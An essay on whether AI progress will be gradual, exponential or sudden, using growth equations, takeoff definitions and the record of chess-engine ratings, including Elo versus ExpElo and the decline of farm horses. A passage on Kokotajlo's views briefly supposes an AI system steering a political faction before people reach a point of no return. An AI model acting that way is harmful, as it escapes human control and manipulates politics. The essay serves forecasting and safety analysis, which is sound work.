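# Whether AI progress will be gradual, exponential or sudden, and why computer chess is a poor guide

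## What gradual, exponential and sudden progress mean

People usually describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning changes in what AI systems can do and in their effects on the world, as gradual, exponential or sudden. If progress is gradual, scores on a stated measure rise by about the same amount every year. If it is exponential, they rise by the same factor every year, so the time they take to double stays the same. If it is sudden, most of the change comes in a short burst, with little warning in the years before.

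If weak AI systems cause small problems well before strong systems can cause large ones, companies and governments will get some practice that helps them prepare. A sudden jump in progress would deprive them of that practice. Computer chess often comes up in this debate because the ratings of chess programs rose along a nearly straight line for decades, and people have drawn opposite lessons from this.

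### When, how, and with what effect

Disputes about AI progress often conflate several questions: when AI will reach some level of capability, what curve its capability will follow on the way, and what curve its effects will follow. Forecasters call a prediction of the date a timeline. They most often mean the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. A takeoff is the transition from AI with limited effects to AI far more capable than people, and it has both a speed and a shape.

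You can infer very little about how suddenly AGI will arrive (the takeoff) from when it will arrive (the timeline). A forecaster who expects AGI in 2060, from a single insight that nobody has had yet, has a long timeline and a sudden takeoff. The timeline is short and the takeoff gradual if the forecaster instead expects AGI in 2030, as the result of progress already well under way.

An AI capability and its effects can also arrive years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three moments: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on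 labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The review also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may come from how the questions were worded, since wording strongly affects answers to such questions.

No one knows how long the effects of AI will lag behind progress in the technology. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, according to research collected by Sarma and colleagues. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch because software spreads over existing networks, so the delay with electricity is at best a loose guide to the delay with AI.

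### The growth equation

For the capability curve there is a standard piece of mathematics. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability on some measure, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the pace of progress. The shape of the curve depends on the exponent r, called the returns parameter, which measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. People disagree about what determines r in AI research, specifically about how much AI systems help to build their successors.

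When r is 0, capability has no influence on its own growth and A rises in a straight line. When r is between 0 and 1, the curve bends upwards but stays below any exponential in the long run. If r is 0.5, for instance, A grows with the square of time. When r is exactly 1, the rate of increase is proportional to A and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, growth is super-exponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. In this equation, such growth is also singular, meaning that A follows a hyperbola that would reach infinity at a finite date.

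Solving the equation with A = 1 at the start gives A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r)) when r differs from 1, and A(t) = e^(kt) when r = 1. With k = 0.5 per year, all four curves start at the same height and with the same slope:

| r | Growth | After half a year | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.27 | 1.56 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
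| 1 | exponential | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | singular | 1.31 | 1.78 | 4.0 | 16 | no finite value |

After half a year, the straight line and the singular curve, which is heading for infinity, differ by less than 5%. A measurement error of a few per cent would be enough to hide that difference, and most measures of AI capability are rougher than that. After three years the singular curve is more than six times as high as the line, and six months later it is at 64 while the line is at 2.75. By the time the data clearly separate the shapes, most of the time for preparation has gone.

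Doubling times are more useful to watch than heights. On the straight line, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes four and the one after that eight. The exponential always doubles every 1.4 years. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 1.17 years, the second 0.83 and the third 0.59, each about 71% as long as the one before. The curve has an asymptote at four years because infinitely many of these intervals add up to exactly that.

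Even a long run of shrinking doubling times would not prove that growth is singular. Under the simple power law, every super-exponential curve is singular, but other equations give super-exponential growth that stays finite at every date. If dA/dt = A log(A), for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential. Ord gives the plainer example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If this pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but has no asymptote. He also argues that no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule out singular growth unless one assumes a form for the equation in advance, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth over one stretch. He therefore treats rising returns as some evidence of an explosion,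 but limited evidence.

The curve may also flatten. Exponential growth in nature usually turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve, which levels off when something runs short. With a ceiling of 20, added in the standard (logistic) way, the exponential in the table would reach 1.27 after half a year instead of 1.28, 3.8 after three years instead of 4.5, and about 18 after ten years instead of 148. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity either. Those who use singular models mean that the hyperbola might fit well over a large range of capability before something stops it.

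The speed of progress is separate from its shape, but people who argue about takeoff often confuse the two. If AI assistance made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, progress would follow A(10t) instead of A(t), so each year would contain what would have been a decade of progress. Linear progress would still be linear, but it would bring much of the danger that people associate with an explosion.

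### What counts as a jump

People use "sudden" both for a break from a trend and for a smooth curve that steepens very quickly. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, gives a workable definition of the break in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes a measure well above the level extrapolated from past progress, and its size is the number of years of past progress that would have brought the same gain. If a score has been rising by 50 points a year and a new system adds 500 at once, the discontinuity is ten years. If a measure has been doubling every two years, a ten-year discontinuity is a 32-fold jump. AI Impacts' example is a 2007 rise in computer chess ratings equal to a little over five years of past progress.

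The definition leaves out first appearances. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress despite being trivial. The definition also relies on judgment, as the group acknowledges, because someone has to choose which trend to extrapolate. That choice can make a smooth curve look like a break. The curve with r = 1.5 in the table has no step, but an observer who fitted an exponential to its first year, when A grew by 78%, would expect a value of 5.6 after three years and find 16, nearly two years ahead of schedule. At 3.9 years A would be 1,600, about nine years ahead.

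This is why a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, is hard to classify. AI Impacts grants that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but says it could feel much like one to people living through it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a similar point about the world economy. Its growth can be called continuous, because ten thousand years of output fit a single hyperbola, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay settles on the accurate description "continuous, but fast".

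### Measuring takeoff by world output

The best-known yardstick for the effects curve comes from a February 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes the test in full in a study of how often world output has broken this pattern.

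Output that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, so a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year and a one-year doubling means 100%. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and needs more than twenty years to double. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the economy therefore goes through a stage of growing about six times as fast as it does today, and that stage is the early warning. In the most abrupt case that still counts as slow, output doubles in four years and doubles again in the fifth, so the world produces four times as much as it did five years earlier. Christiano pictured AI that lifts growth to perhaps 50% a year, followed some years later by AI that lifts it to 100%.

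Older usage was different. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. He would have used "moderate" for most of what Christiano calls slow. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will predictably take "slow" as a claim about long timelines, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A "slow" takeoff may be "even faster" because, in the gradual story, weaker AI systems already do a great deal of useful work in the years before the powerful ones arrive. If the arrival date is the same, the world with the "slow" takeoff is more advanced at every moment up to then.

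One merit of Christiano's test is that statisticians could one day check it, but it is less clear whether it tracks what people care about. Kokotajlo has argued that it does not. He starts from the point of no return, the moment at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both be delayed effects of AI capabilities, but the capabilities and the delays may differ, so there is no obvious reason for the two to coincide. To speed up the whole world economy, firms must design products, test them, build factories and displace competitors who have already paid for theirs. An AI system that steered one political faction might need none of that, and could be worth running at a million dollars a day, even though it would replace hardly any workers at that price.

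Kokotajlo draws a parallel with the year 1700, when European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend. The industrial revolution came later. Critics replied that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then: Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the parallel supported him less than he had thought. The general argument about delays does not depend on it, however, and applies in both directions. He also describes a first AGI that quickly passes the point of no return but is so expensive, at $10,000 for each hour of thought, that the economy still goes through its four-year doubling. Output figures would then show a slow takeoff even though the capability had arrived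 suddenly.

Steady exponential growth in AI may also look sudden in economic data because AI starts as a small part of the economy. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and triples its output every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total growth over the first three years is then 3.2%, 3.6% and 4.7%, which few people would notice, although AI output has risen 27-fold. Five years later, total annual growth exceeds 100%, even though the growth rate of AI output has not changed.

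In this toy economy, the result of Christiano's test depends only on how fast AI output grows. If it triples each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces about as much as everything else combined. By then total output has grown 2.2-fold over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows fivefold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only a third as much as everything else. Total output has then grown by just 49% over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The boundary is at growth of about 3.2-fold a year, and the curve is equally smooth on either side of it.

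The toy model treats AI as a pure substitute for people, but the two together can often produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Such gains would show up in output earlier, which favours Christiano's view, though people disagree about how large they would be. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He has since raised that to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. I think few people would want a plan that depended on which side of that boundary the world fell on.

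Price indexes can also make large differences in AI progress look small. Suppose the world buys a fixed basket of goods for $100, spending half on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it cannot. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55 and the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys 2.0 times as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely changes the output figure, because the goods that stayed expensive make up most of the cost.

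### Scales of capability and the Elo rating

Output comes in units that most people understand, but capability has no natural unit, so the shape of its curve depends on the one researchers pick. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, though both describe the same systems in the same years. Ord points out that singular growth remains singular on a logarithmic scale, because if A goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But one measure can become infinite while another stays finite. When a machine stops making mistakes altogether, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%.

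In chess the usual measure is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result between the players. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score is the average share of the points a player should take, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 100 points higher should take 0.64 of the points. A gap of 200 gives 0.76 and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. Because draws also earn points, the expected score does not determine the number of wins. For example, a player who wins 60 games in a hundred, draws 32 and loses 8 scores 0.76.

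The formula assumes that every player has a positive number called strength, and that two players divide the points in proportion to their strengths. A player three times as strong as the opponent therefore takes three points for each one the opponent takes. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that 400 rating points correspond to a factor of ten. Each 100 rating points of lead multiplies the ratio of strengths by 1.78, so a lead of 200 means a ratio of 3.16 to 1.

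Only the difference between two players' chess ratings affects the predicted result. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no predictions, so a rating of 2800 has meaning only in relation to the opponents against whom the player earned it.

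## What the computer chess record shows

Chess is one of the few activities in which you can compare AI systems built sixty years apart on a single scale. The record makes more sense once you know how programs choose their moves, because that largely determines how much computing each gain in rating requires.

### How a chess program works

A chess program looks ahead from the current position by generating its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those replies, continuing until it reaches a certain depth or runs short of time. It then scores each position where it stopped. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists the usual values: 1 for a pawn, 3 to 3.5 for a knight or bishop, about 5 for a rook and 8.5 to 10 for a queen. Programs adjust the total for features such as king safety and piece mobility.

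The program chooses a move by working backwards from these scores, assuming that both sides will play as well as they can. Each earlier position gets the score of the continuation that is best for the program if it is the program's turn, or worst for the program if it is the opponent's. Repeating this gives a score to every move available now, and the program plays the one with the highest.

Searching ahead in chess is hard because the number of positions grows so quickly with depth. Players usually have 30 to 40 moves to choose from. Programmers call one move by one player a ply. At 35 moves per ply, a search of four plies ends in 1.5 million positions, and a search of six plies ends in 1.8 billion.

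Programs can skip most of this work. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a score of 3 and is now examining another. If the opponent's first reply to the new move holds the program to 2, the program can abandon that move, because the other replies can only lower its score. This method, alpha-beta pruning, does not affect the quality of the final choice. At best it cuts the number of positions to roughly the square root, so one more ply multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35. Later programs also search unpromising moves less deeply, which risks missing something but brings the factor below 2, according to Regan.

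If each ply takes six times as much computing as the last, searching three plies deeper takes 216 times as much. In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson set versions of his program Belle to search to different depths and played them against each other. Each extra ply added about 200 Elo points, though a later experiment found smaller gains beyond seven plies. A gain of 200 points for six times the computing is about 257 points for ten times the computing. As long as that rate holds, exponential growth in computing will raise a program's rating in a straight line. If computing stops growing, the rating will stop rising unless the software improves.

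### From Bernstein to Stockfish

By 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program that could play a complete game on an IBM 704 mainframe. Ten years later MacHack became the first program to play in a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. In the early 1980s Belle and Cray Blitz earned the first ratings above 2200, the usual threshold for a chess master. HiTech passed 2400 in 1988, and around the same time Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, becoming the first program to defeat a grandmaster under tournament conditions.

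Deep Thought's successor was Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips that examined 200 million positions a second. It lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. After a major upgrade it won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

Within about a decade, ordinary computers were playing better than any person. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, records that Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of chess programs in 2006. Kasparov's best rating was 2851. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament against people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play.

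In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. It puts less effort into searching deeply and more into evaluating each position with a neural network. Its creators rated it at just under 3500. The best program on the Swedish list had reached 3529 by 2019, so on this rough comparison a very different method produced a rating close to the existing trend. Stockfish, an open-source program, began using a neural network for evaluation in 2020 and now leads the main rating lists.

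### The jump of 2008

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) looks for breaks in that line. It uses the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, as listed by the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. Measured against a linear trend, no rise equaled ten years of earlier progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years. This is presumably the jump that AI Impacts elsewhere dates to 2007 and puts at a little over five years.

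Even four years may be an overestimate. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that two changes affected the list at the same time. The association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz machine with four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. A new version of Rybka, Deep Rybka 3, also took the lead. Two other rating lists jumped at about that time, although their hardware had not changed, so some of the rise was due to better software. Progress on the Swedish list had averaged about 50 points a year since 1985. At that rate, four years of progress is 200 points, and the new computers could account for more than half of that.

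A list that uses standard hardware tends to make progress look jumpier than it is. Computers improve every year, but the testers replace theirs only occasionally, so several years of improvement show up at once. Between 2007 and 2012, the top rating on the Swedish list made all its progress in one such jump and otherwise fell about as often as it rose. Grace points out that the falls make little sense as a record of the best available play, since the older programs still existed.

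### How much of the rise came from computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, assembled a longer record, from Bernstein's program to a version of Komodo that played in 2019. On average, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and programs' computing use grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Each tenfold increase in computing came with a gain of 242 points. Deep Blue's designers had expected 200, and Belle's results imply about 257. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in ratings to computing, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

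The 88% figure measures how closely ratings followed computing, and it comes from just 31 programs. It cannot separate two causes that rose together. Suppose faster computers had added 17 points a year and better software another 20, both steadily. Ratings would still have risen in step with the logarithm of computing, and the same calculation would have attributed nearly the whole rise to computing. Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading by citing engineers' experiments and the large sums people spent on hardware. Both are good evidence that computing helps, but neither shows how much of the rise came from computing and how much from software. They also acknowledge that the contribution of computing implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

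Their measure of computing, the number of chess positions a program examines per second, partly reflects software, because more efficient code can raise it on the same machine. They also found that the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, while ratings kept rising. A good desktop processor of 2021 could run Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, at about 71 million positions a second, roughly a third of Deep Blue's speed. Stockfish is still stronger by hundreds of rating points.

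A better test is to swap programs and machines. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for such experiments. He wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. One experiment would measure how little computing a new program needs on an old machine to beat the old program. The other would measure how much computing an old program needs on a new machine to match the new program.

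Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already done much of the first experiment. He played Stockfish 8 against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs, and worked out its rating at each speed. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, about 2850, at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. It needed between a hundred and a thousand times less computing than older programs to reach the same rating. Hippke did not reduce the memory to what a 1994 machine would have had, so his results probably overstate Stockfish's performance a little. Regan cites a similar result from 2014, when a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster.

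The reverse experiment followed in 2021. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern hardware. It drew 18 and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 points behind. These results, together with Hippke's, fill in a small table:

| | Machine from 1994 | Machine from about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2850 (version 8) | 3630 (version 13) |

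The total gain from the top left to the bottom right is 1,215 points, and software's share of it depends on the order of the swaps. Moving Rebel to the new machine first adds 274 points, and replacing Rebel with Stockfish then adds the other 941, so software accounts for 77%. Switching to Stockfish first adds about 435 points, and the new machine then adds the remaining 780, so software accounts for 36%. These shares are rough because the two old machines were not identical, the versions of Stockfish differ, and the ratings come from separate sources. But both shares are several times the 12% that Thompson and colleagues leave for everything except computing.

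The new machine alone added 274 points and the new program alone about 435. Together they added 1,215, and the extra 500 or so points from combining them are Christiano's third factor. Rebel's author had no reason to design it to make good use of a computer some 200 times faster than the ones it ran on. On such a computer, Rebel gained only about 119 points per tenfold increase in speed, half of Thompson and colleagues' figure.

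Any single program shows the same flattening. Houdini 3, from 2013, gained 303 points when its search doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move, but only 79 when it doubled from 2 million to 4 million. Each program's gains from additional computing shrank, but the overall chess record stayed a straight line because people kept replacing programs with ones that could use more computing.

Over shorter periods, hardware and software contributed more equally to progress in chess. On a public rating list, Stockfish 13, from 2021, was rated 379 points higher than Stockfish 3, from 2013. Desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over those years, and giving the older version eight times as much computation closed half the gap.

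### Forecasts of chess

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat a world champion in a match 39 years later. To go from a beginner's rating of about 800 to a champion's rating of about 2700 in ten years, programs would have had to gain 190 points a year, about five times the rate in Thompson and colleagues' data.

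David Levy, an international master, did better when he bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½. He was safe for about another decade, until Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989.

A straight-line projection would have predicted both dates well. The best programs of 1980 were rated around 2000, and in 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that the top rating had risen by about 40 points a year since 1960. At that pace, a program rated 2000 in 1980 would reach Levy's 2380 in 1989 and Kasparov's 2851 in 2001. At 50 points a year, the later average on the Swedish list, it would pass Kasparov's rating in 1997, the year he lost to Deep Blue.

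This comparison makes extrapolation look more reliable than it was, because both rates come from calculations made after 1980. Simon and Newell had no trend to extend, because no program had yet played in a tournament. By 1990 there was plenty of data, but the experts who knew it best still drew opposite conclusions. After extensive experiments with programs playing themselves, Hans Berliner's group, which had built HiTech, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's designers projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with important lines followed much further, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue between the two predictions. The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1998 chart shows a notably straight line up to Deep Thought's successor of the early 1990s, but Deep Blue falls well below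 it, with a rating of 2700 to 2750.

### Where the ratings come from

The early ratings rest on very few games. Regan estimates that people and machines played notable games under standard tournament conditions only in the low hundreds over forty years, with a dozen at most for any one version of a program. He tried to get around the shortage by rating the moves themselves, based on how they compared with a strong program's choices. By that method, Deep Blue played at 2850 in 1997, give or take 190 points, and Chess 4.7 played at 2120 in its match with Levy, give or take 490. He concludes that progress was steady and that the early estimates were about right. He also concludes that gains in Elo flatten over time, though his method is less precise above 3000, where much of the flattening would be.

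Once programs were clearly stronger than people, testers rated them by their games against one another. The long-run charts join these ratings to earlier ones from games against people. Thompson and colleagues use games against people up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that, so their method changes just as programs become superhuman. *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), the source of a widely used chart, combines figures from Chess.com with the Swedish list.

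Ratings also depend on which programs play each other. The 379-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 comes from a list with many different programs. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones, the gap was 631 points. A change of method can also shift ratings. At the start of 2012, all the top programs on one list, the Chess Engine Grand Tournament, dropped by around 200 points, although every program available the month before was still available.

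For the same reasons, no single figure measures how strong the best program is today. On Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, a list kept by an independent tester, the best version of Stockfish had 3920 points in 2026. But Pohl fixes the scale by setting Stockfish 19 at 3905, and he calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks that engines no longer have realistic human ratings. Chessdom's *New record* reports a rating of 3707 for an earlier Stockfish on the list of the Top Chess Engine Championship. The highest figure on the Swedish list in July 2020 was 3558. The testing group CCRL publishes separate lists for different time limits and variants of chess (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). Stockfish 18 had a rating of 4103 on its list for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions (*The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics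 (14th March)*, 2026). The difference between any two of these figures does not measure progress.

Draws make further gains harder to measure. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder (2026) ran 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other programs. Stockfish won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew the other 16,705 (62%). Its score of 64% puts it only about 100 rating points above its average opponent.

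Regan argues that if the best programs can nearly always hold a draw, there is a limit to how far any player's rating can exceed theirs. Suppose that a perfect player never lost to today's best program but drew half their games. The program would score 25%, so the perfect player's rating could be only about 191 points higher. If nine games in ten were draws, the difference would shrink to about 35 points. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the ceiling at about 4000, assuming that chess is a draw with perfect play. That number means little without a stated rating scale, but if he is right about draws, ratings must level off however fast computers become.

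## One chess record, three different curves

The same chess results can produce a straight line, an exponential or a sudden reversal, depending on what goes on the vertical axis. The best program's Elo rating rises in a straight line, while the strength it represents grows exponentially. The program's expected score against one particular person stays near zero for decades, climbs to almost one within about 15 years, and then hardly changes.

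### Elo and ExpElo

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten published a chart of chess ratings on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The best programs' ratings had risen along a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten concluded that exponential improvement in the inputs to AI may bring only linear improvement in its performance, and used this to argue against an intelligence explosion.

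Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo is really exponential improvement. Felten answered them a few days later in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He defined a second rating, ExpElo, as the exponential of Elo. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but both always give the same predictions. He points out that taking the exponential of any measure that grows linearly produces one that grows exponentially.

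ExpElo, defined as 10^(Elo/400), is the strength term in the Elo formula. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year, its ExpElo grows 33% a year and doubles every 2.4 years. Over forty years, the program gains 2,000 Elo points and its ExpElo rises 100,000-fold.

Even the doubling time depends on a convention. Felten did not specify how large a factor each rating point should represent. If 400 points meant a factor of 100 instead of 10, ExpElo would double every 1.2 years. The predictions would stay the same as long as the formula used the square root of the ratio.

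Felten thought people should choose the measure that best captures what they mean by intelligence at the task, and for chess he chose Elo. Arpad Elo proposed his system long before anyone argued about AI progress, and chess officials adopted it. The U.S. Chess Federation also divides players into classes (expert, master and so on) that are each 200 Elo points wide.

Felten's first reason protects him from one common complaint. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected, in a discussion of Go, that someone can always find a metric afterwards that turns progress into a straight line. Felten didn't pick Elo afterwards. But the evenly spaced classes don't favour Elo over ExpElo, because each class is also about 3.2 times as strong as the one below it. They suggest that players find it convenient to group themselves by equal ratios of strength, which is compatible with either scale.

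A reader named Sami Liedes rejected the whole question. He argued that we only have a ranking of players from worst to best, so any numerical scale is arbitrary and its growth rate is not evidence of a general trend. Felten accepted that this was arguably right for chess, but he thought other tasks had a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that an image recognition system gets wrong.

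Liedes's objection goes a little too far, because chess results show how often one player beats another as well as which is stronger. For example, one program might score 76% against an opponent while another scores 51%. But the results only measure success at winning points, not how much intelligence an extra point required. Error rates have the same problem. If a system's errors fall from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, its accuracy seems to level off at 90%, 99% and 99.9%, but the average number of images between errors grows exponentially, from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

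Felten's comparison of inputs with outputs partly holds on the new scale. In the data that Thompson and colleagues collected, ten times as much computing came with 242 more rating points, which is a fourfold increase in strength. So output grew more slowly than computing even in ExpElo. But it still grew exponentially, and "exponential in, slower exponential out" is a much less striking claim than "exponential in, linear out".

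### The score against one person

Suppose a program gains 50 points a year while one person's rating stays fixed. The table starts twenty years before the two are equal.

| Years from equality | Program's Elo lead | Program's ExpElo divided by the person's | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −1,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| −15 | −750 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| −10 | −500 | 0.056 | 5% |
| −5 | −250 | 0.24 | 19% |
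| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 250 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 | 95% |
| 15 | 750 | 75 | 98.7% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |

The second column is a straight line, the third is an exponential, and the last is an S-curve that rises mostly in the middle decade. The program's expected score grows by about 7 percentage points a year when it and the person are about equal, but by less than 0.1 percentage points a year two decades earlier. Fifteen years before equality, the program would be expected to score less than 0.1 points in a six-game match against the person. Someone who judged it only by such matches would see almost no progress, even though its rating was rising as fast then as it did later.

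Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made this the theme of his December 2025 essay "Horses". Progress in engines was steady, he writes, but "equivalence to horses was sudden." Conffab's *Horses* (2025) reproduces his example, which opens the essay. Steam engines appeared around 1700 and improved by about 20% a decade for two hundred years. For the first 120 years, horses "didn't notice at all". Between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

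In his chess example, programs improve by 50 Elo points a year, and a grandmaster who wins 90% of games against them loses 90% a decade later. That reversal is too fast for the stated rate, which adds only 500 points in ten years. If the two sides are equal at the midpoint, the grandmaster's expected score drops from 81% to 19%. A drop from 90% to 10% takes 763 points, or about 15 years. A grandmaster who started at 90% would still score 34% after ten years. Winning 90% of games outright requires an even larger rating lead, because some games are draws. His main point still holds, since 15 years is a short part of a record that covers more than sixty.

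His last example is a chart of technical questions answered at Anthropic between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Answers from AI rose sharply from October 2024 and outnumbered answers from people by early 2025. This is much faster than the change in chess, but the chart measures how often staff used a system, which can change as soon as the system becomes good enough or easy to reach. Answers from people declined only gradually, so the total probably rose, and staff may not have asked a colleague some of the questions they asked AI.

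### What happened to the horses

Jones's engines and chess programs both improve steadily, but in different senses. The engines improve by 20% a decade, which is exponential growth that doubles performance every 38 years and multiplies it by 38 over two centuries. Chess ratings rise by a constant amount, so the two examples have the same shape only if chess is plotted in ExpElo.

Jones's horse figures are wrong. Marketplace (2013) reports that American farms had 18.7 million horses and mules in 1930, and the official census in USDA's *Horses and Mules* counted 7.6 million in 1950, a fall of 59%. The decline was also well under way by 1930. According to Time, the country had 23.0 million horses in 1910, not counting mules, and 21.5 million in 1920.

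*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the U.S. Department of Agriculture, gives a longer series. The last two columns are averages calculated from its totals.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Yearly loss since the previous date | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | | |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.7 million | 3% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 0.5 million | 3% |
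| 1950 | 7.8 million | 0.7 million | 6% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 0.6 million | 10% |

The number of animals fell in a nearly straight line for almost four decades. Because roughly the same number disappeared each year, the losses grew as a percentage of the animals remaining. By the 1959 census the total was just under 90% below its 1920 level, so the fall took about forty years, rather than the twenty Jones gives. Southeast AgNet (2026) calls the change over the same period gradual. Tractors on American farms went from 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, doubling about every eight years.

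However, Jones is nearly right if we measure the work horses did. Csorba gives the number of machines on farms and the average area each one covered. In 1941, horses pulled the mowers on about 74% of the mown acreage. By 1956 their share was about 5%, and the area mowed with horses had shrunk by more than 90%. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

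The share of mowing done by horses is like the share of points grandmasters win against computers. Both depend on how two competitors compare, and both can reverse while the machines improve smoothly. The number of horses fell later than their share of the mowing because farmers could keep a horse they hardly used.

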